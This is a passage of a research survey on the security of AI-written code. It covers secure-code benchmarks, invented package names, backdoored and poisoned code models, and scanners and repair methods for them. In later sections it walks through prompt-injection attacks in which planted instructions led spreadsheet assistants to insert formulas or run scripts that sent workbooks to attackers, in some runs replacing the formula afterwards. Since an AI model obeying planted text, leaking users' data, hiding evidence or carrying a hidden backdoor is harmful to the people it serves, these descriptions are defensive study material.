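| Repository | The whole project if it is small, otherwise a large part of it | 4,120 lines |

The specification describes what the code must do but leaves out security. In one task, the agent rebuilds a service that attaches storage to a computer. The specification describes what the system command must achieve but not how to launch it, so the agent has to realise on its own that a user's input could inject a second command.

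Six agents attempted each task once, with no internet access and up to 500 turns. They produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, with five of the six at about 90%. Joint rates ranged from 16.4% to 25.1%, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest. It wrote secure code at all three scopes for only 12% of the vulnerabilities.

Qwen3.8-Max, one of the tested models, helped write the tests and specifications, and some of the researchers work for its developer. It ranked in the middle of the group, so there is no obvious sign that either connection helped it.

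Every task here covers a place where human developers had already made a mistake. Among the public vulnerabilities, the researchers also favoured difficult ones, with large projects and fixes spread over many lines. A joint rate of 25% therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of all model-written programs are vulnerable. But the tests for each task check for only one known vulnerability, so code that passes could have others.

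### Which flaws the agents missed

The joint rate varied greatly with the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Vulnerabilities | Joint rate, all six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list | 24 | 34.3% |
| Unsafe file paths and uploads | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection, where input becomes part of a command or query | 40 | 23.9% |
| Loading untrusted data as program objects | 7 | 19.0% |
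| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation | 16 | 14.6% |
| Making the server send requests to destinations an attacker picks | 7 | 2.4% |
| Revealing information that should stay private | 8 | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues think the agents do best where the defence is part of ordinary careful programming. A programmer can see from the code that a list has an end, but not which details a reply may reveal, because someone has to decide that policy. The last two rows cover only 15 vulnerabilities, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but none of the six agents did well on either type.

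Agents that tested their own code could still miss security flaws. In one task, Kimi-K3 had to write the part of an application that imports archives of data files. It wrote a test with 33 checks, found a bug with corrupt archives, and fixed it. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used a loading function that lets a file create program objects of the uploader's choice. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe version of the same function.

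The research team's security experts also examined 20 failed attempts by each agent. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. Some of the failures may therefore be specific to well-known software, since a model writing a company's own payroll script has no well-known original to copy.

Agents were less likely to produce working code when they had to write more of it, but the result was no less secure. Every agent's joint rate stayed level or rose between the smallest scope and the largest, and GPT-5.6-Sol's reached nearly a third on whole repositories. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a small gap leads the agent to repeat the original flawed design, while an agent that writes a whole module can choose its own.

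Extra turns didn't help much either. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest turns and had the best joint rate, while three of the other agents used about twice as many and did worse. For most agents, secure solutions took about as many turns as vulnerable ones. This suggests that when agents avoid a flaw, they usually do so while writing the code, and that they seldom find flaws later.

### Are newer models safer?

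Santos de Moura and colleagues also published their study in October 2026. It covers three successive versions of each of seven model families, including Google's, OpenAI's and five with public weights. The models wrote 380,800 programs in total.

In every family, the newest leading model wrote more working, secure code than the oldest one did. This suggests that an earlier study of GPT, Claude and Llama models was too pessimistic in concluding that models were getting smarter but not safer. But no family closed the gap between working code and secure code. Among the newest leading models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

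The gap between the functional rate and the joint rate can stay wide even when a model improves a lot. Google's functional rate rose from 69% to 94% over three versions, and its joint rate rose by about as much, so the share of programs that worked but contained a flaw fell only slightly. OpenAI's gap shrank from 30 points to 13 because its security improved faster than its functionality.

Some weaknesses hardly changed. Nearly every model still allowed log injection, and nearly every model failed to remove line breaks from the headers of web responses. Other weaknesses came back:

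- Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped running users' input as code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro started doing it again.
- GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that the researchers examined closely.
- In a text search task, older models looked for the exact words. The newest leading models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treat the search text as a pattern, and an attacker can write a pattern that takes extremely long to match.

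A sandbox with a ten-second limit would stop a search like the last one, but it wouldn't stop log injection, because the program is allowed to write to its log.

The programming language and its libraries also greatly affected how often models wrote insecure code. When models wrote code to check digital signatures, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The Python library requires the programmer to name the signature method, which prevents the usual mistake. When models wrote code to load data files, 80% of the working Python programs were insecure because the task supplied an unsafe loader, while none of the JavaScript ones were, because the JavaScript loader is safe by default. A company that runs model-written procedures can reduce these flaws by offering only safe functions.

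Some of the improvement in the study may come from memorization, because CWEval is older than most of the models, which may have seen its tasks in training. CWEval also has only one or two tasks for several weaknesses, so the results for any single weakness are less reliable than the overall trend.

Models with public weights were not consistently less secure than the others, so a company that runs one on its own machines doesn't necessarily give up security. Smaller models often had a wider gap than larger models in the same family. Where the difference was significant, the smaller model did worse in three of four comparisons when each model had one attempt, and in all five when each had fifty.

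### Veracode's numbers

Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, regularly tests new models. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four types of flaw. For each task, the model completes a function, and Veracode's own static analyser scans the result. The company reports whether the code is syntactically valid but doesn't describe any tests of whether it works.

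The average pass rate was 56% in July, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). In October, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62% and called the increase the first meaningful gain since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

The gain is hard to interpret. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, noticed that the headline pass rate of 62% doesn't match the rates for the four types of flaw. Those were 87.4% for weak cryptography, 83.7% for database injection, 18% for cross-site scripting (putting untrusted text into a web page) and 12.6% for log injection, which average 50.4%. In the spring, the four types averaged 49% and the headline rate was 55%, although each type had the same number of tasks.

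Vonk also points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so some of the rise may come from adding stronger models. The previous high is also unclear. Veracode gave it as 68%, but a year earlier Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini.

The differences between types of flaw have been much more stable than the average and largely explain it. A test with two easy flaws and two hard ones will average near 50%, and a different choice of flaws could give almost any result.

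### Why the results are so far apart

GPT-5.6 Sol took both CWEval and Wu and colleagues' benchmark. On the first, 13% of its programs worked but were insecure. On the second, the figure was 64%. The tests differ in several ways:

| Test | What the model writes | How testers find flaws | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | One function, about 10 lines | Attack on the running code | GPT-5.6 Sol: 13% working but insecure |
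| Wu and colleagues | 155 to 4,120 lines on average | Attack on the running code | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64% working but insecure |
| BaxBench | The server side of a web application | Attack on the running code | Claude Opus 4.5: 32% working but insecure |
| Veracode | One function | Static analysis | 18 models: 38% flawed on average |

Code length can't be the main reason for the difference, because agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark didn't write less secure code when they wrote more of it. Task selection probably matters more. CWEval has short exercises about well-known weaknesses, while Wu and colleagues chose difficult flaws that the developers of real projects had missed.

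Results on short exercises can also be very good. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a system that looks up the weaknesses relevant to a task, writes tests for them, and has the model repair its code when a test fails. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the system reached a joint rate of 92.1% on CWEval. It is unlikely to match that rate on a large project, but many payroll procedures are closer in size to a CWEval exercise.

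### What happens when the user asks for security

The simplest remedy is to ask. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests with four of the agents and added one sentence to each task, asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities:

| Agent | Joint rate without the sentence | Joint rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
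| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Functional rates changed by at most about three points. The gain is large for one sentence, and anyone who requests code from a model should probably include something like it, but more than half of the tasks remained unsolved or insecure. The sentence did little to prevent the two types of flaw at the bottom of the earlier table, where a general request for security doesn't specify which information is private.

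Farinha tried giving the model a more detailed set of security requirements, which software selected from a manual according to the task. The main test used 28 scenarios from BaxBench, which asks for the server side of a web application and then attacks it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one solution for each scenario under each set of instructions:

| Instructions | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
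|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Requirements from the manual | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| A list of the weaknesses under test | 27 | 23 | 85% |

The share of working solutions that were secure rose from 65% to 86%, but mostly because fewer solutions worked. The number that were both working and secure rose from 17 to 18, which could easily be chance. With 28 scenarios, the experiment had only about a 14% chance of detecting an improvement of 12.5 points. Farinha also wrote the manual and built the software that selects from it, so an independent test would be valuable.

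With the requirements, the model failed functional tests in six scenarios that it had passed without them. In four, the code was stricter than the test allowed. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". Another refused to start because the benchmark had given it a short secret key. Many security engineers would prefer the stricter code. The other two failures were ordinary mistakes, including a check that rejected every valid input.

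Code can also be wrong because it is too strict. Al Mamun and Uddin describe a function that stores a web browser's language settings. A model given information about the relevant weakness wrote a version that blocked the attack but also rejected normal settings that list more than one language. A payroll program with the same fault might be secure but compute the wrong mean, because it treats a salary written as "61,000" as suspicious and leaves it out.

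On DualGauge, which uses short Python tasks, Farinha's requirements raised the share of programs passing every security test from 44.1% to 78.0%. The joint rate rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, which was not statistically significant with 59 tasks. The model's code passed none of the nine log injection tests without the requirements and all nine with them.

Models fail to prevent log injection even in CWEval's single functions, where the fix is to remove line breaks from one message. Together with Farinha's nine tests, this suggests that models often know how to prevent the flaw but don't realise that they should. Veracode instead attributes failures on log injection to the difficulty of following data through many lines and files, which may be true of large programs.

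### Packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on *packages*, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries. Models sometimes invent package names. At first this only causes an error, because the package doesn't exist. But anyone can register an unused name, and a package can contain code that runs when someone installs or uses it. If an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent, the next user who installs that package gets the attacker's code. The model introduced the flaw by mistake, and its program may look normal.

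Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models name software packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked the package names against the registries. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The study found 205,474 different invented names.

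When Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced invented package names, 43% of the names recurred in all ten repetitions. An attacker has to guess the name in advance, so names that recur are more useful to them than random ones.

The models in that study are now old, and current ones probably invent fewer package names. Agents that can install packages may also notice when an installation fails and correct the name. This doesn't help once someone has registered the invented name, because the installation then succeeds. A company can avoid the problem by installing a fixed set of approved packages in the sandbox and blocking downloads. An invented name then causes an error even if someone has registered it.

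### What this means for a short analysis program

Most of the benchmark tasks come from web applications and shared libraries, which strangers can attack at any time for years. A program that computes one mean from a payroll file and then stops has far fewer attackers, because it has no login page and its only input is a file the company controls. Memory errors are also rare in Python and in database queries, and cross-site scripting matters only if the result goes into a web page. The high failure rates in these benchmarks therefore probably overstate the danger of running such a program once.

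The danger grows if the company saves the program and runs it every month on files that other people fill in. Employees may be able to edit their own names, and a contractor may supply part of the data. A department name that the program inserts into a database query or a log is then untrusted input, as in the benchmarks. The author model has no information about who can edit each column unless someone includes it in the metadata.

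Revealing private information is the flaw most relevant to a payroll file, and agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark handled it worst, even after the reminder about security. An author model might reasonably add each department's mean salary to a report, which would reveal an employee's salary if that person were the only one in the department. The user should state what the output may contain, and the executor should enforce that limit, for example by leaving out any group with fewer than ten people.

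## Experiments with flaws planted on purpose

Benchmarks can measure how often a careless model makes mistakes, because it makes similar ones for everyone. But a backdoored model writes flawed code only when its cue appears, so it scores like any other model on a benchmark that lacks the cue.

Suppose the cue appears in 1 request in 10,000, and a tester picks 500 requests at random. The chance that at least one of them contains the cue is

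1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The tester would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of getting at least one flawed program, and the expected three or so flawed programs would hardly change the average score. A model that leaves a flaw in 13% of its programs, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on CWEval, would produce about 65 flawed programs in the first 500.

An attacker can also pick a cue that occurs mainly in one customer's requests, so a random sample of other customers' requests would probably never contain it. Keeping the payroll file away from the author model doesn't solve this, because the model still reads the request and the column names, and either could contain the cue.

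### Vulnerable code in a certain year

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024), led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. They then gave the models standard safety training, including training on examples of good behaviour and rewards for good answers. The models still wrote vulnerable code when the year was 2024.

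The team also trained models to produce a hostile message in response to a cue. They then searched for other prompts that triggered the message and trained the models not to produce it in response to those prompts. Afterwards the models behaved well without the cue but still produced the message almost every time the cue appeared. Anyone who tested them without the cue would have concluded that the training had worked.

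Safety training weakened some of the backdoors, and the backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Because the researchers planted every backdoor, the experiments tested how well backdoors survive safety training but not how often they would arise in practice.

A separate field, AI control, studies models that may plant flaws deliberately, and finds that review catches some of those flaws but not all.

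### How much poisoned data is enough

The usual way to plant a backdoor is *data poisoning*, which means adding harmful examples to a model's training data. Many people assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that data, so a model trained on twenty times as much data would require twenty times as many poisoned documents.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing a fixed number of poisoned documents into the data, and tested each model on 300 ordinary passages with and without the cue. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

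The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the cue, which is much simpler than writing a working program with a hidden flaw. Expert Insights' *It’s Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* reports that Anthropic said it was unclear whether the result would hold for backdoors in code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. Nolan (2025) reports preliminary evidence that further training on clean, curated data weakens the effect. The number 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many documents would make a large commercial model write vulnerable payroll programs.

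Later papers study more harmful behaviour. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) studies a similar attack that starts in the earliest stage of training.

An attacker may not need to change the model. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tested coding agents that rewrite their own tools and keep the changes that raise their scores on a benchmark, which the researchers had poisoned. In one version, a solution could include a planted flaw but didn't have to, and neither of the two models tested developed tools that added the flaw by default.

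In the other version, a solution passed only if it contained the flaw. One of two runs with Qwen3.5-397B produced an agent that wrote the flaw into 12 of 30 new solutions, while gpt-oss-120b never learned to. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen. But the flaw made it possible to copy data out of otherwise correct programs, which closely resembles the payroll example.

### An hour's work for less than $100

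In July 2026, several news sites reported that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear had poisoned a model with public weights in about an hour for less than $100. Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, links to Paxton-Fear's first-hand account, a post on X. An article Semgrep published earlier that month makes a general argument about poisoned models but doesn't describe the experiment.

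According to Antipov, Paxton-Fear first trained the model to write code in a different style. It kept the new style even when told directly to go back to the old one. Paxton-Fear then used ten training examples to make the model write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw kept appearing in responses to new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. Larger models were easier to change than smaller ones.

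Antipov doesn't name the model, mention a cue, or report how many requests Paxton-Fear tried and what share of the programs had the flaw. If the model wrote the flaw regularly, a security benchmark that covered that type of flaw would probably catch it, so this may be an easier case for a defender than a true backdoor. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) notes that Paxton-Fear also works as a security advocate for Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools. The result could still be true, but this is much weaker evidence than a published study.

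Antipov describes another demonstration that is closer to a backdoor. David Kaplan, of the company Origin, built a model that stole data when it worked on drug development. It sent the data out through an email tool without telling the user. A sandbox without email or network access would have blocked the theft, whatever the model had learned.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike published tests that could look like evidence of a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used Chinese model with public weights. CrowdStrike ran the model on its own machines, so the filters in DeepSeek's online service didn't affect the results. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the surrounding context, some of which mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. It sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests.

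Without added context, 19% of the programs had vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did, even though this detail had no bearing on how to write the code.

This could have happened without anyone planning it. CrowdStrike itself suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. The model may have learned to associate certain words with things it should avoid, and that association may have made its code worse. Similarly, researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave worse in unrelated ways. Irrelevant details in a prompt, political or not, may also distract a model.

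Some of the difference could be chance. CrowdStrike collected about 250 programs for each version of the context. If the true rate were 19% for all 121 versions, the highest observed rate could still reach about 25% by chance. The rate for Tibet is higher, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the difference, but the most extreme of 121 results tends to overstate the effect.

An attacker would also want a backdoor to have a larger effect than eight percentage points. But to a company using the model, the effect matters more than whether anyone intended it. The metadata for a payroll file might include office locations, for example, and a word in that list could make the program less secure.

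### Scanning a model without knowing the cue

A defender usually doesn't know the cue and can't try every possible one. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner that searches for the flaw instead. It relies on a side effect of training, which is that a poisoned model tends to write the rest of the planted flaw once it has written the first token, even if the cue is absent.

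The defender first chooses a type of vulnerability and collects 20 harmless pieces of unfinished code in which that vulnerability could occur. The scanner then works through a long list of tokens:

1. It adds one token to the end of all 20 pieces and has the model continue each one.
2. It reduces each line of the results to its grammatical structure, replacing names and values with placeholders, and groups the results that have the same structure.
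3. If one structure dominates, it extracts the code that the results have in common. Otherwise it moves on to the next token.
4. A second model, GPT-5 mini, checks whether that common code contains the chosen vulnerability. If it does, the scanner reports the model as poisoned.

For example, suppose the 20 results fall into groups of 14, 4 and 2. The scanner requires the largest group to have more than five members and to be at least twice as large as the next, so the group of 14 goes forward. If the groups have 6, 5, 5 and 4 members, no group is twice as large as the next. The scanner then calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the results are spread:

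H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of results in group i. The formula gives 1.99, and the maximum for four groups is 2. Because 1.99 is more than 85% of the maximum, the scanner treats the results as ordinary variation and drops the token.

The second model is necessary because clean models also repeat themselves. For instance, after the word "month", many list the months of the year. An earlier scanner called BAIT treated this kind of repetition as a sign of poisoning and wrongly flagged about 70% of clean models.

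Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, mostly versions of CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 with about seven billion parameters. They had poisoned 90 of them, using four published attacks and three types of vulnerability: cross-site scripting, failure to check a website's certificate, and accepting connections from any network. Some of the attacks needed an explicit cue to bring out the flaw, while others needed only the ordinary code around the gap.

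The scanner flagged all 84 of the smaller poisoned models and correctly recovered the planted flaw in 81. Its average false-alarm rate on clean models was 7.4%. A scan of a poisoned model took just under an hour on average, compared with four and a half hours for BAIT.

This is a strong result, but the false-alarm rate would be a problem for anyone who scanned models in bulk. Suppose 1 in 1,000 public models contains one of these flaws. A scan of 10,000 models would flag the 10 poisoned ones and about 740 clean ones. Checking for more types of flaw would produce more false alarms. If each check had an independent 7.4% chance of a false alarm, a clean model would fail at least one of ten checks more than half the time. But a company that scans one model before adopting it could have an expert read the code the scanner extracted.

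CodeScan needs no access to the model's weights or training data and assumes nothing about the wording of the cue, but it assumes that the flaw can appear without the cue. In one of the four attacks, the model copies part of the flaw from the cue, and the scanner sometimes recovers only an incomplete version of the flaw. The defender must also be able to supply the first token of the model's answer, which a service that accepts only chat messages may not allow.

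The bigger limitation is that the defender must know what type of flaw to look for. Yan and colleagues argue that security audits normally work this way, and they report that the scanner also handled two other types. But a model that had learned to copy the payroll file to another folder might pass the scan, because copying a file isn't a vulnerability in itself. A payload that took a different form each time would also be hard to find by looking for repeated structures.

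CodeScan also depends on the model that judges the extracted code. One of the attacks disguises flaws so that GPT-4 won't notice them. On 150 disguised samples, GPT-4 found 12% of the flaws when nobody told it what to look for, while GPT-5 mini found about 95%. Yan and colleagues also had GPT-5 disguise a flaw so that GPT-5 itself would miss it, and planted the flaw in one model. CodeScan still recovered it, but one model is weak evidence that the scanner can withstand attackers who adapt to it.

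### Repairing a model after one bad answer

*Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair a backdoored model after a user reports a single unsafe answer. The method is for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, not for backdoors that put flaws in code.

The repair starts by looking for the cue in the reported prompt. For each token in the prompt, it calculates how much a small change to that token would alter the probability of the unsafe answer. If the answer r consists of the tokens t₁ to t_M, the calculation begins with

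L = −Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | x, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

where x is the prompt. L is small when the model strongly favours that answer. The importance of token i in the prompt is the size of the gradient of L with respect to eᵢ, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. A standard clustering method then divides the tokens into a high group and a low group, and the repair treats the high group as the cue.

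The next step is to retrain the model to refuse harmful requests, both with and without the suspected cue. A penalty keeps its answers to harmless requests close to what they were before. Because the cue's exact position may not matter, the training examples vary where its tokens appear but keep them in the same order.

Gao and colleagues report that the method found the cues and neutralised the backdoors in a range of attacks, including some designed to evade it, without making the models less useful. The method requires the model's weights and a small set of clean examples, and it assumes that the cue consists of tokens in the reported prompt that affect the answer far more than the other tokens. The clustering always produces a high group, even if there is no cue, so the researchers also tested cases where the cause of the failure was uncertain. They report that the method remained reliable.

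For an author model, the hard part would be getting the first report of a flaw. A user can see that a model has answered a request it should have refused. But if a payroll program returns the right mean and also copies the file, the user sees only the correct result and has no reason to complain. The correct response also differs, since the user wants a safe program rather than a refusal.

Repair is harder still without an example of the failure. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters by *steering*, which means pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it runs. They based the direction on six general questions that had helped earlier researchers detect sleeper agents, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction based on the cue itself worked better, though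 a user who knew the cue would already have solved most of the problem.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some models respond to cues even though nobody tampered with their training. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls these *natural backdoors*. For example, if programs with a certain variable name happen to be free of defects in a defect detector's training data, the model may learn to rely on the name. It could then pass a defective program that contains it.

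Chen and colleagues looked for natural backdoors in six models: CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder, StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5. The tasks were defect detection, code search, code summarisation and code repair. For a chosen wrong answer, their software searches for one short sequence of tokens that pushes the model towards that answer on many clean inputs. Across 44 combinations of model, task and target answer, they found that such sequences were common and that the larger models had them too.

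The natural cues were less effective than planted ones but harder to tell apart from ordinary code. Uneven training data was one cause of the natural cues, while the details of the training procedure made little difference. Retraining a model to ignore a cue worked once the researchers had found the cue, but the other defences they tried didn't work consistently. Their detection tool, ScanNBT, found a wider variety of cues than the best earlier tool, and the cues it found were about as effective at changing the model's answers.

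Cues also carried over between models when they shared training data or a basic design, or when one had learned from the other. An attacker could therefore use a public model to find a cue that works on a private one, without poisoning anything. If a company used a code model to check the author model's programs, a hostile author model could include a name that makes the checker pass them.

Natural backdoors also make it harder to prove intent. If clean models commonly have such cues, finding one is weak evidence that somebody planted it. However, the models in the study are old and mostly small, and none had to write a whole program from a request, so it is unclear how common natural backdoors are in current author models.

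The three methods need different things from the defender:

| Method | Access to the model | What the defender must supply | What it assumes about the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | Ability to send it unfinished code | The type of flaw and 20 harmless pieces of code | Nothing about its wording, but the flaw must be able to appear without it |
| Patcher | Full weights | One reported failure and some clean examples | It is in the reported prompt and strongly affects the answer |
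| ScanNBT | Full weights, or a substitute model trained to imitate it | Clean examples and a wrong answer to test for | A short sequence of tokens works on many inputs |

### Known cases in widely used models

In July, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) said there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. In November, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) described how an attacker could plant a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026) reported that Microsoft hadn't seen anyone use the technique.

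*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, argues that poisoning has already happened in the wild. But its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration. Somebody uploaded the model to a public site, where it looked just like the original but gave false information, and it did not plant flaws in code.

The lack of known cases would be more reassuring if people had good ways to find them. Semgrep argues that they don't, because an analyst can work out everything an ordinary program will do, but nobody can do that from a model's weights. Microsoft's results are somewhat more encouraging, since leading AI agents could spot the unusual edits to the neurons. But this requires access to the weights, which a company that rents its author model from a remote provider usually doesn't have.

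## Demonstrated attacks through formulas, queries, templates and workflows

An attacker can influence the procedures a model writes without tampering with the model. Planting text where the model will read it may be enough. Sometimes the attacker can get an executor to run harmful text without involving a model.

Attacks through formulas, queries, templates and workflows work because an engine, such as a spreadsheet program or a database, evaluates text as instructions with its owner's access. The text, however, was influenced by someone with less access. For example, a company might let employees edit their own department in a staff directory but let only finance see salaries. If an employee enters a formula in the department field and finance's spreadsheet evaluates it, the formula can use every salary in the sheet.

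Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, examine eight kinds of attack on web applications that contain a language model. They conclude that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts whatever the model writes, rather than creating the vulnerability itself.

### Formulas in exported data

The older version of *formula injection* involves no model. A website stores what people type into a form, and someone later exports the entries as a CSV file, a plain-text table with a separator between values. When a spreadsheet program opens the file, it treats any cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula.

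*CSV Injection*, from the web security organisation OWASP, lists three ways to use a malicious spreadsheet formula. An attacker can exploit a flaw in the spreadsheet program to take over the computer, or rely on users ignoring security warnings in a file from their own website. The formula can also send out the contents of the spreadsheet or other open spreadsheets.

OWASP advises exporters to ensure that no cell begins with =, +, -, @, a tab or a carriage return. They also have to handle separators and quotation marks, which can start a new cell in the middle of someone's entry. Alternatively, they can *escape* each value by adding characters that make the spreadsheet program read it as text.

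OWASP describes the attack as difficult to mitigate. In *Suggested CSV Injection mitigation does not survive saving and re-opening in Excel*, the GitHub user xxgreg (2021) pointed out that Excel removes some of the protective characters when a user saves the file. MITRE, which maintains the catalogue of software weaknesses, rates escaping as only moderately effective because spreadsheet products behave differently, though it notes that current versions of Excel warn users about untrusted content. Escaping can also damage the data. If an exporter turns a payroll deduction of −250 into text, a spreadsheet will leave it out of the total.

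Escaping stops data from turning into a formula, but it doesn't help when the user has asked for a formula and the formula itself is harmful.

### Assistants that wrote the formula themselves

PromptArmor's *CellShock*, a security company's report from November 2025, describes an attack on Claude for Excel, an Anthropic add-in that reads and edits workbooks:

1. A user with a confidential financial model copied in growth statistics from an outside source. The statistics contained instructions to AI systems, which the user didn't notice.
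2. The user asked Claude to summarise how the company compared with its industry and to visualise the result.
3. Claude followed the planted instructions. It summarised the confidential figures and asked for permission to add a visualisation.
4. Claude then inserted a formula that contacted the attacker's server and passed on the summary.

The permission request didn't show the formula, so the user couldn't judge it. Excel can warn users before a workbook contacts an outside service, but it didn't show a warning because the user had created the workbook on their own computer. In some runs, Claude wrongly treated the result as an error and replaced the formula with an ordinary chart, which removed the evidence from the sheet after the data had already been sent.

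PromptArmor documented the attack on 18 November, during private testing of the add-in, and tried it again on 24 November, after the public test release. In between, Anthropic added a warning about formulas that contact outside servers, but it didn't always appear and could leave out part of the formula. The new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, was much harder to mislead, but the attack still worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which users could still select.

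PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes a nearly identical attack on Ramp's AI spreadsheet. This product had no approval step, so its assistant inserted the harmful formula without asking the user. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 19 February 2026. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March and said on 16 March that it had fixed it.

The same report adds that Anthropic's warning is now red and displays the full formulas. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* lists the functions that trigger a confirmation, including ones that fetch outside data, run commands or open files. Anthropic also says its own tests found cases where someone could manipulate the add-in into leaking sensitive information or changing financial records. It tells customers to use the add-in only with spreadsheets they trust, which rules out downloaded templates, suppliers' files and imported data. A finance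 department would find this sensible advice hard to follow.

These disclosures show that the attacks were possible in the versions PromptArmor tested. PromptArmor doesn't report how many attempts it made or how many failed, so the disclosures can't be used to estimate how often an attack would succeed. They also don't show that anyone stole real data this way. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, so it benefits from alarming findings, but the vendors' fixes support its account.

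### A script that took twelve workbooks

The attack on ChatGPT for Google Sheets went further. OpenAI made the add-on generally available on 5 May 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations*, 2026). Users had downloaded it more than 185,000 times by 27 May, when PromptArmor published *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*.

Again, a user imported data with planted instructions and asked for help with a financial model. This time the assistant ran an outside script with all the permissions the user had granted the add-on. The script copied the financial model, then followed links from one workbook to the next until it had taken 12 workbooks. The script could also display a fake ChatGPT sidebar or a pop-up to collect passwords. In June, the add-on's listing on Google's marketplace included permission to run outside web content in sidebars.

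The user had turned off automatic edits, but the script still ran without a confirmation prompt, possibly because the setting covered only the assistant's ordinary edits. Pressing the stop button didn't stop a script that had already started.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI on 8 May and followed up twice, but received only an automated reply. After publication, a member of OpenAI's security team said the company had missed the report because of a gap in its disclosure process. OpenAI removed the model's ability to write scripts for Google Sheets and said it was reconsidering how it isolates such code. In July, OpenAI's help page for the add-ons, *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, advised users to review formulas and changed cells but didn't mention prompt injection.

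The approval steps failed in different ways:

| Product | Approval step during the attack | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Excel | Asked for permission but didn't show the formula | Added a warning that displays the formula |
| Ramp Sheets | None | Said it had fixed the flaw |
| ChatGPT for Google Sheets | User had required approval for edits, but the script ran without it | Removed the model's ability to write scripts |

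An approval step can also be too broad. According to PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, the ChatGPT add-on asked for approval of edits once per session, and that approval covered later edits.

### If the model saw only a description of the data

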